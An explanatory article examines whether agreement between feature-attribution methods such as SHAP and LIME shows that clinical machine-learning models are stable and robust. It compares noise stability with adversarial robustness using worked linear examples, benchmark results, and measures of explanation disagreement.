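# Explanation consistency as evidence of stability and robustness in machine-learning models

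## What is an explanation-consistency check?

An explanation-consistency check compares several explanations of machine-learning predictions to see whether they identify the same input features as important. Such checks are common in medical research, where a model may predict a disease from a patient's record without showing how it reached the prediction. When the explanations agree, some researchers conclude that the model will keep predicting correctly even if its inputs change slightly.

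Most of the models in question are classifiers, which are functions that take an input, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and return a score or probability for each possible label, such as "diabetic" or "not diabetic". Developers train a classifier instead of writing its rule by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples with known labels. The result is often a neural network or a collection of hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can see the reasons for a single prediction just by inspecting it.

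A feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each input feature a number for its contribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use the example of a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache get positive weights, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one, so a doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge of flu. This is a local explanation, because it covers one prediction for one patient. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole population, and researchers often build one by averaging the size of local attributions over many patients. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

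### Four attribution methods

Saliency maps are the simplest of the common methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed them for image classifiers. For an image $I_0$ and a class $c$ with score $S_c$, they took the gradient

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ measures how fast the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. The map displays the absolute values of these entries as an image.

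A gradient only describes how the score changes very close to the input, so it can miss a variable's contribution where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map gives no credit to $x$, the function's only variable.

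Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline: a reference input against which the method measures each feature's contribution. For images this might be an all-black picture. The method travels in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulates the gradients of the model $F$ along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

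The attributions add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$. In the flat-function example, the variable now gets the full attribution of 1 with a baseline of 0.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, does without gradients and so works on any classifier. It makes many altered copies of the input by randomly removing or changing features, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that lie close to the original. Then it fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to these results. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

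$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weight, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The user has to choose how wide "near" is, and because the copies are random, two runs on the same patient can give different numbers.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, with the features as the players and the prediction as the gain. The calculation starts from a base value, the average prediction when no feature is known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one moves the expected prediction. Since the size of each move can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders:

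$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(B_\pi \text{ and } i) - v(B_\pi)\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, and the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$ in which they can be revealed. The set $B_\pi$ contains the features that come before feature $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The base value plus all the attributions equals the prediction. Exact computation is slow with many features, so software generally approximates the attributions, often by assuming that the features are independent.

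Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns the SHAP values under one particular choice of weights, but not under the weights LIME normally uses. Two sound methods can divide the credit differently even when both are computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero for both variables and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. SHAP averages over the orders in which the variables can be added, and gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, so a disagreement between methods need not mean that one of them is wrong.

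### Two kinds of check

A cross-method check applies different explanation methods to the same model. If LIME and SHAP rank the model's features similarly, there is cross-method agreement. A cross-model check applies the same explanation method to different models. For example, a researcher might train a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) for the same task, then apply SHAP to both. If the results are similar, there is cross-model agreement.

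*Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes* contains small examples of a cross-model check and a cross-method check. The study predicts injury risk from eleven features, including joint angles, landing force and age. The cross-model check applies SHAP to a logistic regression, which is a linear model, and to a small neural network. Peak hip adduction angle, a measure of how far the thigh swings inward, ranks first in both models, and the second and third features swap places. The cross-method check applies SHAP and LIME to the neural network. Both methods rank the hip angle first and the inward movement of the knee second, but they swap the third and fourth features.

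The study ran the cross-method check on the network because it had already found high agreement between SHAP and LIME on the logistic regression, where agreement was partly "expected by construction". Both methods were approximating the same linear function, so their agreement could be partly due to the simplicity of the model.

Most clinical studies compare rankings informally, by looking at the top three, five or ten features. Statistical measures of agreement also exist, and the choice of measure can change whether the rankings count as consistent.

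### The practice in health research

Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) give the fullest account of these checks in medicine, in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*. They surveyed 71 publications from 2017 to 2021 that explain models of tabular and time-series health data, and they list 15 of these as consistency assessments. All 15 use SHAP, and six also use LIME.

According to the survey, researchers often use agreement between explanations to get a first idea of a model's stability (under accidental disturbances such as sensor noise) and robustness (to deliberate changes meant to cause an error). The reasoning is that if several methods give similar explanations of an accurate model, the model should be giving correct answers "for the same reasons" on equal or similar inputs over time. If several models yield similar explanations, they may have found common patterns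 in the data and be using them to decide. Di Martino and Delmastro infer that the model should then cope with both random changes and adversarial examples, without systematic misclassification.

Inferring robustness from consistent explanations takes two steps. The first is to infer from similar explanations that the model made its predictions for similar reasons. This depends on the explanations being faithful, meaning that they accurately describe what the model does. The second is to infer from similar reasons that the model's predictions on perturbed inputs are correct. A consistency check provides evidence only that the explanations are similar, since it compares explanations and does not count how many predictions change when the inputs do.

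In a typical comparison from the survey, Yıldırım and Özdemir (2021) used 520 records of signs and symptoms to train two diabetes models, a random forest and a gradient-boosted ensemble, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors. SHAP ranked the same three features highest for both models (excessive urination, excessive thirst and gender), and the top ten also overlapped heavily. LIME ranked features similarly for the two models on selected patients, but Di Martino and Delmastro note that a few local matches are not enough to show that LIME's global explanations converge.

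Oba and colleagues (2021) changed the model and the explanation method at the same time. To explain predictions that a patient's diabetes would worsen, they compared SHAP values for three tree ensembles with the attention weights of TabNet, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each feature. Current severity, blood sugar and glycated haemoglobin (a marker of average blood sugar) ranked highest in every model. This agreement is reassuring but perhaps not very surprising, since most doctors would have named the same three features. Features that predict an outcome this strongly are likely to rank highly under almost any model and method.

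Two models can also share a feature ranking and still make quite different predictions. In a 2021 study of breast cancer survival, Moncada-Torres and colleagues compared a conventional survival regression with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program. The SHAP explanations for the two models largely overlapped, but XGBoost was considerably more accurate.

Results for lung cancer were more mixed. In *A Comparison of Explanations Given by Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Duell, Fan and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict death among 49,456 synthetic patients, whose records imitate those of an English cancer registry. The model was right 78 per cent of the time. They explained its predictions with SHAP, LIME and Anchors, a method that searches for an if-then rule sufficient to keep a prediction unchanged. For a 75-year-old man whose cancer had spread, all three methods identified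 distant spread as the most important feature. SHAP ranked lymph-node involvement second, LIME ranked the behaviour of the tumour second, and Anchors identified no other feature.

Di Martino and Delmastro report the match on distant spread as global, but the three-way comparison that Duell and colleagues print covers only this one patient. Duell and colleagues also collected the top feature from each method for 1,000 test patients, and the three standard measures of cancer stage (distant spread, lymph nodes and tumour size) dominated. This fits medical knowledge well, but it is a weaker finding than patient-by-patient agreement, because two methods can rank the same features highly overall while disagreeing about many individual patients. Kapcia and colleagues (2021) used the same dataset with a random forest and found that SHAP and averaged LIME scores were close for almost all of the 20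 features, with age as the exception.

The drug-safety comparison is probably the most informative of these, because the importance of some of its features is known in advance. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Pharmacovigilance*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of tree ensemble on 158 features to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attack, in Western Australians over 65. The models were 70 to 72 per cent accurate. Two of the features were random numbers with no predictive value, which a good explanation method should rank near the bottom.

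Besides LIME and SHAP, they used two older global measures. Mean decrease in impurity (MDI) adds up how well the splits on a feature separate the classes inside the trees. Mean decrease in accuracy (MDA) measures how much accuracy drops when a feature's values are shuffled in the test data. The table ranks the features by their average importance across the three models, from 1 (most important) to 158 (least).

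| Feature | MDI | MDA | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 | 10 | 57 |
| Sex | 5 | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Random decimal number | 8 | 157 | 35 | 61 |
| Random whole number | 10 | 158 | 139 | 86 |

LIME is the outlier on age and sex, and it ranks age only four places above a random number. Ward and colleagues suggest that variation between LIME runs may be the cause. The survey's summary, that all methods rank sex and age highly, does not fit these figures. In the two left-hand columns, MDI and MDA agree on the top feature, so a check that compared only the top feature would count as a success. But MDI also ranks both random numbers in the top ten, because of its known bias towards features with many distinct values.

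The same study shows that cross-model agreement can depend on the explanation method. By MDI, celecoxib, a painkiller suspected of raising heart risk, ranks first or second among 19 musculoskeletal drugs in two of the models but eighteenth in the third, XGBoost. By MDA, it ranks first or second in all three. Because the models were the same, a researcher using only one of these measures could have reported agreement or disagreement, depending on which one they chose.

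### Warnings and continued use

Di Martino and Delmastro say that comparing explanations is straightforward and requires few resources, but they urge caution with the results because small changes to the input can easily disrupt many popular explanation methods. They write that agreement among such methods cannot exhaustively assess a model's stability and robustness. For firmer conclusions, they suggest sensitivity analysis, which measures how a model's output responds to deliberate changes in its inputs, though they doubt that even this will be fully conclusive. Galinkin (2022) goes further in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, concluding that adopting current explanation methods may be worse than not using them.

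Researchers still make this inference despite these warnings. In 2026, *Explainable tabular deep learning models for antenatal cesarean delivery prediction* applied SHAP and then LIME to one clinical case. Both methods identified the mode of the woman's last delivery as the decisive feature. From this match in a single patient, the paper concludes that the model's decision boundaries are "robust and not overly sensitive to small perturbations". A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes, so this is a claim about how the model would treat inputs other than the one explained.

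Other recent papers claim less. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, also from 2026, found that SHAP and LIME shared the same top three features: the heart's pumping efficiency, diabetes and age. It calls this "robust evidence for clinical feature prioritization", which concerns which features matter, and makes no claim about noise or attack. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends that researchers add other methods to SHAP to "confirm robustness", but doesn't make clear whether that means the robustness of the explanation or of the model.

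Explanation methods can also disagree. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and feature shuffling, and found that the highest correlation between methods was about 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match. If agreement is evidence that a model is dependable, a correlation this low should be evidence against it. If agreement mostly reflects how the methods work, or how obvious the main features are, then neither agreement nor disagreement is much evidence about the model.

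When explanations agree across methods or models, is that a good reason to expect the predictions to hold after noise or an attacker alters the inputs?

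## How do stability and robustness differ?

Random noise and an attacker can change an input by the same amount but affect the prediction very differently. Noise moves the input in a random direction, and most directions are harmless, whereas an attacker looks for the most harmful one. A model can therefore be very stable under random noise and still have almost no robustness to attacks.

### Definitions

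A model's stability at an input $x$ is the probability that its prediction survives a random disturbance $\delta$ drawn from a stated distribution $D$:

$$S(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim D}\big[\hat{y}(x + \delta) = \hat{y}(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the label that the model predicts for $x$. A stability of 0.99 means that, on average, one noisy copy in a hundred gets a different label. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of image classifiers, uses almost the same formula under the name "probabilistic robustness". It compares the noisy prediction with the true label, but only counts inputs that the model classifies correctly without noise. For those inputs, the true label is the same as $\hat{y}(x)$, so both formulas give the same result.

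A stability figure means little unless the noise is stated too. One ordinarily trained classifier kept 98 per cent of its correct predictions when uniform noise moved each pixel value by up to 0.03, but only 47 per cent when the limit was 0.12. An average can also hide images with lower stability. At the lower noise level, about one image in ten had a stability below 99 per cent.

Robustness at $x$ is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, write it for a model with two labels, whose score $f$ is positive for one label and negative for the other:

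$$\Delta(x) = \min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x)\,f(x + r) \le 0$$

The length $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature, so $\Delta(x)$ is the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Benchmarks often fix a size limit instead and test whether any change within it causes an error. Many limit the largest change to any single feature rather than $\|r\|_2$.

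Which property matters more depends on the threat. Zhang and colleagues consider the probabilistic measure more practical, because many applications only need to keep the risk of error below an acceptable level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly criticises training against the worst case as too conservative. But this argument assumes that bad inputs occur by chance, and their rarity offers little protection if someone is searching for them.

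### The square-root gap in linear models

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives both quantities. Let the score be $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with weights $w$, a constant term $b$ and a decision threshold of zero. The margin is then $|f(x)|$. A change $r$ to the input alters the score by $w \cdot r$, which can never exceed $\|w\|\,\|r\|$ in size and reaches that limit only when $r$ points along the weight vector. The nearest change of decision is therefore at a distance of

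$$\Delta(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|}$$

Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $d$ features. Some of the noise raises the score and some lowers it, so much of it cancels out. The total change in the score has a standard deviation of $\sigma\|w\|$, and the probability that the decision changes is

$$\Pr[\text{change}] = \Phi\left(-\frac{|f(x)|}{\sigma\|w\|}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta(x)}{\sigma}\right)$$

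where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Decisions start to change often only when $\sigma$ is comparable to $\Delta(x)$. But noise of that size in every feature has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so it must be longer than the attacker's change by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$.

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues proved bounds on how long random noise can be before it changes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of decisions. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the average length is between about $0.31\sqrt{d}$ and $1.07\sqrt{d}$ times the average adversarial distance.

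Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example with small colour images, which have 3,072 features. Suppose a linear model misclassifies 1 per cent of noisy copies of an image when $\sigma = 0.1$. The typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original image, but the nearest misclassified point is 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer.

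The gap is much smaller when a model has few features. For a logistic regression on eleven features, like the one in the study of injuries among adolescent athletes, $\sqrt{d}$ is only about 3.3. A model that takes thousands of pixels or sensor values as input can much more easily be stable without being robust.

### Two classifiers with the same weights

Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, differ only in their constant terms. Each uses 10,000 features scaled from 0 to 1, and every weight is 0.01, so the weight vector has length $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1$. For an input whose features all equal 0.5, the weighted sum is 50. A's constant term is −49.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5, and B's is −49.995, which leaves a margin of 0.005.

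Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per feature changes either score by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$. A's margin is ten times this standard deviation, so the noise almost never changes its decision. B's margin is a tenth of this standard deviation, so the noise changes its decision with probability $\Phi(-0.1)$, or about 0.46.

An attacker can deliberately choose changes that all lower the score. Lowering every feature by the same small amount $s$ lowers the score by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times s = 100s$. A shift of 0.005 per feature brings A to its threshold, and a shift of 0.00005 brings B to its threshold. Any larger shift changes the decision.

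| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Chance that the noise changes the decision | about 1 in $10^{23}$ | about 46% |
| Coordinated shift per feature that reaches the threshold | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Total length of that shift | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The noise has a total length of about 5, so A withstands random changes ten times longer than the deliberate change that defeats it. If an attacker can alter each feature by 1 per cent of its range, A is stable but not robust, and B is neither. The labels depend on these limits, so A would count as robust against an attacker who could change each feature by only 0.1 per cent.

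### Attackers with partial control

Real attackers may be able to change only part of an input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study a version of this called semi-random noise. They choose $m$ directions at random in the $d$-dimensional input space and let the attacker find the smallest combination of those directions that changes the classification. With $m = 1$ this is random noise, except that the attacker chooses the sign, and with $m = d$ it is an ordinary adversarial attack.

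If an attacker can change a linear classifier's input only along $m$ random directions out of $d$, they can use only the part of the weight vector $w$ that lies within those directions. On average, this part has a fraction $m/d$ of the vector's squared length, so its length is about $\|w\|\sqrt{m/d}$. The smallest change that alters the prediction is therefore about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as it would be if the attacker could use every direction. With 1 per cent of the directions, the change has to be only about ten times as long, which may still be too small to see in an image.

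The same factor appears if the attacker controls only 100 of classifier A's 10,000 features, because all the weights are equal. The attacker would have to lower each of the 100 from 0.5 to 0, a change of total length 5. For B, lowering each by 0.005 would be enough. Having only partial control therefore makes A much harder to attack but hardly affects an attack on B.

### Non-linear models

Most models that need explaining are not linear. The 2016 paper extends the $\sqrt{d/m}$ result to classifiers with curved boundaries, as long as the curvature is small. To measure curvature, Fawzi and colleagues fit balls against the boundary from both sides and take the radius of the largest ball that fits at the tightest point. The curvature $\kappa$ is one divided by that radius, so a flat boundary has zero curvature.

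Their condition is roughly that $\kappa\,\Delta(x)$ is below $0.2\,m/d$ for the boundaries with nearby classes. When it holds and $m$ is fairly large, the smallest semi-random perturbation is very likely to be between about 0.875 and 1.45 times $\sqrt{d/m}\,\Delta(x)$. The condition becomes stricter as $m$ falls, so purely random noise requires the flattest boundary.

They tested the prediction on four trained neural networks: one for handwritten digits, one for small colour images and two for the large ImageNet photo collection. Even when the attacker could use only 1 per cent of the dimensions, the average distances were 4 to 10 per cent above the prediction. This is good evidence for the formula in those networks, though they checked the curvature only on two-dimensional slices of the boundary.

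Ford and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019. For each test image, they compared the distance to the nearest error they could find with the noise level that caused errors 1 per cent of the time. For most images, this distance was close to what the linear formula predicts. The largest departures came from a network trained on adversarial examples, for which the errors were further away than predicted.

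Many of the clinical models in explanation-consistency checks are ensembles of decision trees. The curvature theorem does not cover them because it requires a smooth decision boundary. A tree splits on one feature at a time, so its boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. Ford and colleagues use a more general result that does apply, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a geometric fact about normal distributions that makes no assumption about the model. If a model errs on a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies are within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This bounds the distance from the noisy copies, not from the original input, so it does not determine the model's robustness at that input.

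### What each property implies about the other

Robustness implies stability against noise shorter than $\Delta(x)$, because no change that short alters the prediction. This guarantee is weak in high dimensions, where mild noise in each feature adds up to a large total length. For classifier A, it covers noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.005 per feature, although A easily withstands ten times as much.

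A model that is unstable under noise of a given size is also not robust to attacks of that size. Random noise changes B's decision 46 per cent of the time, and an attacker could use any of the noisy inputs that change it. A noise test can therefore show that a model is fragile under attack.

Stability does not imply robustness, as classifier A shows. There is an exception if the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian, because the error rate then determines the distance to the boundary exactly:

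$$\Delta(x) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Even then, the tester has to see some errors. With a standard deviation of 0.05, A would make none in any feasible number of trials. Raising the standard deviation to 0.2 and letting a few features leave the range from 0 to 1 would change about 0.6 per cent of its decisions, and the formula would then give the correct distance of 0.5. For a curved boundary, the formula is only an approximation and may be a poor one.

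Two equally accurate models can differ greatly in robustness if one has learned a more fragile pattern. The 2015 paper describes tiny images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, where the images with vertical lines are also slightly brighter. A linear classifier can label every image correctly from the brightness alone, and a quadratic classifier can do so from the direction of the line. In a four-pixel version, a change of length 0.1 is enough to fool the linear classifier, while the quadratic one withstands any change shorter than about 0.71.

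### Does training for one help with the other?

If stability and robustness are linked, training a model to resist one kind of disturbance might also help it resist the other. Noise training adds random noise to the training examples. Adversarial training adds perturbations chosen to maximize the model's loss (its penalty for wrong or unsure answers) within a size limit, then adjusts the model to reduce that loss.

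In 2019, Ford and colleagues found that noise training and adversarial training each improved, on average, both tolerance of noise and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

In a larger 2025 benchmark, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared 229 models across seven image datasets and found more mixed results. The table shows their results for one network design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. The attack is a strong one devised by Carlini and Wagner, and the stability columns count only images that the model classified correctly without noise.

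| Training method | Accuracy without disturbance | Accuracy under attack | Stability, noise up to 0.03 | Stability, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 49.2% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Adversarial training improved both stability and robustness, while noise training improved stability but gave no protection against the attack. Surprisingly, adversarial training also improved stability more than noise training did. When the test noise was Gaussian with a limit of 0.12, the adversarially trained model kept 91.5 per cent of its correct predictions, while a model trained on Gaussian noise kept 70.5 per cent.

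This does not really contradict the 2019 result, because noise training can move the decision boundary further away on average and still leave it within the attacker's reach. Even if B's margin grew tenfold, a shift of 0.0005 per feature would bring B to its threshold.

The stability columns also make adversarial training look better than it is, because they leave out the images that the model gets wrong before any noise is added. Multiplying accuracy by stability gives the share of all test images that a model classifies correctly both before and after the noise. With noise up to 0.03, this share is about 93 per cent for both the ordinary and the noise-trained model, but 84 per cent for the adversarially trained one. With noise up to 0.12, it is 80 per cent for the adversarially trained model, 66 per cent for the noise-trained one and 45 per cent for the ordinary one. A hospital that expects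 only slight sensor noise and no attackers might reasonably prefer one of the less robust models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a hybrid method that looks for adversarial examples surrounded by the largest regions of error. It did slightly better than standard adversarial training on stability and on accuracy on undisturbed inputs, but slightly worse under attack. It took 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for adversarial training and 3 for noise training.

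*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) injected structured noise into a network's layers. This protected against strong attacks better than adding plain Gaussian noise to the inputs, but standard adversarial training still produced more robust networks.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, adapt adversarial training to improve stability. They start from a bound that amounts to

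$$\Pr[\text{error under noise}] \le \frac{\text{average loss under noise}}{\text{smallest loss at any error}}$$

Lowering the average loss lowers the numerator, so the method trains on adversarial examples but gives less weight to the most extreme ones. It consistently improved stability.

This evidence comes mainly from images, which have thousands of similar features. It may not apply to patient records, where one feature can be a person's age and the next a yes-or-no symptom.

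### Other uses of the words

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) use "robustness" to mean tolerance of random noise, which is stability in the sense used here. Di Martino and Delmastro treat the two terms together and ask for similar predictions and explanations on equal or close inputs over time. A model whose predictions never changed could therefore still fail their criterion if its explanations changed.

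"Stability" can also describe a learning algorithm. An algorithm is stable if changing a few training examples and retraining makes little difference to the resulting model. This differs from the stability of a finished model. An algorithm could produce nearly the same classifier B every time, and B would still change its decision under slight noise.

"Robustness" often also refers to performing well under distribution shift, a lasting difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a hospital might replace its scanner or begin to treat an older population. The definitions above concern small changes around a single input, so a model that satisfies both could still perform badly on a new group of patients.

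The EU's AI Act divides the subject differently again. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backup systems as one way to achieve robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*). Adversarial examples fall under paragraph 5, on cybersecurity. The Act's "robustness" therefore includes much of what machine-learning researchers would call stability, while the Act treats resistance to adversarial perturbations as part of security. Nolte and colleagues (2024) try to bridge this gap between the legal and technical vocabularies in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A noise test would be relevant to paragraph 4, but it would not show that a system meets paragraph 5.

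These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear. The text of Article 15 is unchanged, but the Commission may limit how it applies to some products where other EU rules give at least equivalent protection.

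## How much do explanation methods agree, and why?

A consistency check needs a rule for deciding when two explanations match, and changing the rule can reverse the result for the same pair. The result also depends on which methods the researcher compares, since some are almost the same calculation under different names.

### Measures of agreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) bases its measures of disagreement on interviews with 25 data scientists who used LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Almost all of them said that the raw numbers were not comparable, because a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value measure different things. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what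 order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the score. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

Four of the measures use only the $k$ features with the largest attributions in each list, ignoring plus and minus signs when ranking. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the two sets of top features, feature agreement is the share that they have in common:

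$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if its attribution has the same sign in both, and signed rank agreement requires both conditions.

Rank correlation compares the whole order, or the order of a set of features that the user selects. Krishna and colleagues use Spearman's coefficient. For $n$ features without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks, it is

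$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It equals 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A related measure, pairwise rank agreement, is the share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order.

Suppose two methods explain the same patient's predicted risk of diabetes and return these attributions:

| Feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
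|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | +0.40 | 1 | +0.20 | 3 |
| Body mass index | +0.30 | 2 | +0.35 | 1 |
| Age | +0.25 | 3 | −0.30 | 2 |
| Blood pressure | +0.06 | 4 | +0.05 | 4 |
| Smoking | +0.04 | 5 | +0.03 | 5 |
| Sex | +0.02 | 6 | +0.01 | 6 |

Both methods have the same top three features, but each of the three has a different rank in the two lists, and the signs for age are opposite. The squared rank differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the rank correlation is $1 - 36/210$, or 0.83. The table compares each score with the average score for two randomly ordered lists with random signs.

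| Measure | Score | Average for random lists |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement, top 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement, top 3 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Signed rank agreement, top 3 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Rank correlation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.87 | 0.50 |

A researcher could truthfully report either perfect agreement or none. The perfect score would not help a doctor who wanted to know whether age raised a patient's risk.

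The chance level is $k/d$ for feature agreement and $1/d$ for rank agreement, where $k$ is the number of top features compared and $d$ is the total number of features. With 20 features, as in the lung-cancer data described earlier, two random top-five lists share 25 per cent of their features on average, and they share three or more of the five about 7 per cent of the time.

Explanation methods can agree by chance, especially when there are few features to choose from. Two top-five lists drawn from the same seven features must share at least three, and random lists share 71 per cent of their features on average. Clinical papers that report an overlap among the top features seldom compare it with the overlap expected by chance.

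### How much six methods agreed in 2022

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by fitting a weighted linear regression. The plain gradient is a saliency map that keeps its plus and minus signs. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input.

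They used four datasets: COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants; German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants; a collection of news sentences; and photographs. By their count, they explained eight models, ranging from logistic regression and tree ensembles to neural networks for text and images.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Some pairs consistently agreed well, notably the plain gradient with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients. But methods from different pairs, such as the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, consistently disagreed.

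Agreement was lower on the text model. With each word as a feature and $k = 11$, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement between the plain gradient and Gradient × Input was 0.61, well above the chance level of about 0.25, since 11 words were about a quarter of an average sentence.

The image results show how much agreement can depend on the choice of feature. LIME and KernelSHAP divided each photograph into patches and had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. The gradient-based methods explained the same network pixel by pixel, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

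Disagreement was generally at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression, and stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because German Credit has more features, which can be ordered in more ways. Chance alone would produce some of the difference between the datasets, since random lists have a rank agreement of 14 per cent with COMPAS's seven features and 5 per cent with German Credit's 20.

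In a separate study, they showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose a method for its reputation or because its result matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and five described no way of resolving the disagreements.

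### Why methods agree

Some methods have to agree because of how they work. Take a linear model with score

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j x_j + b$$

The gradient for feature $i$ is $a_i$ everywhere, so Gradient × Input returns $a_i x_i$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero averages the same constant gradient along its path, and returns

$$x_i \int_0^1 a_i\,d\alpha = a_i x_i$$

Occlusion, a method that sets one feature to zero and records how far the score falls, gives

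$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) = a_i x_i$$

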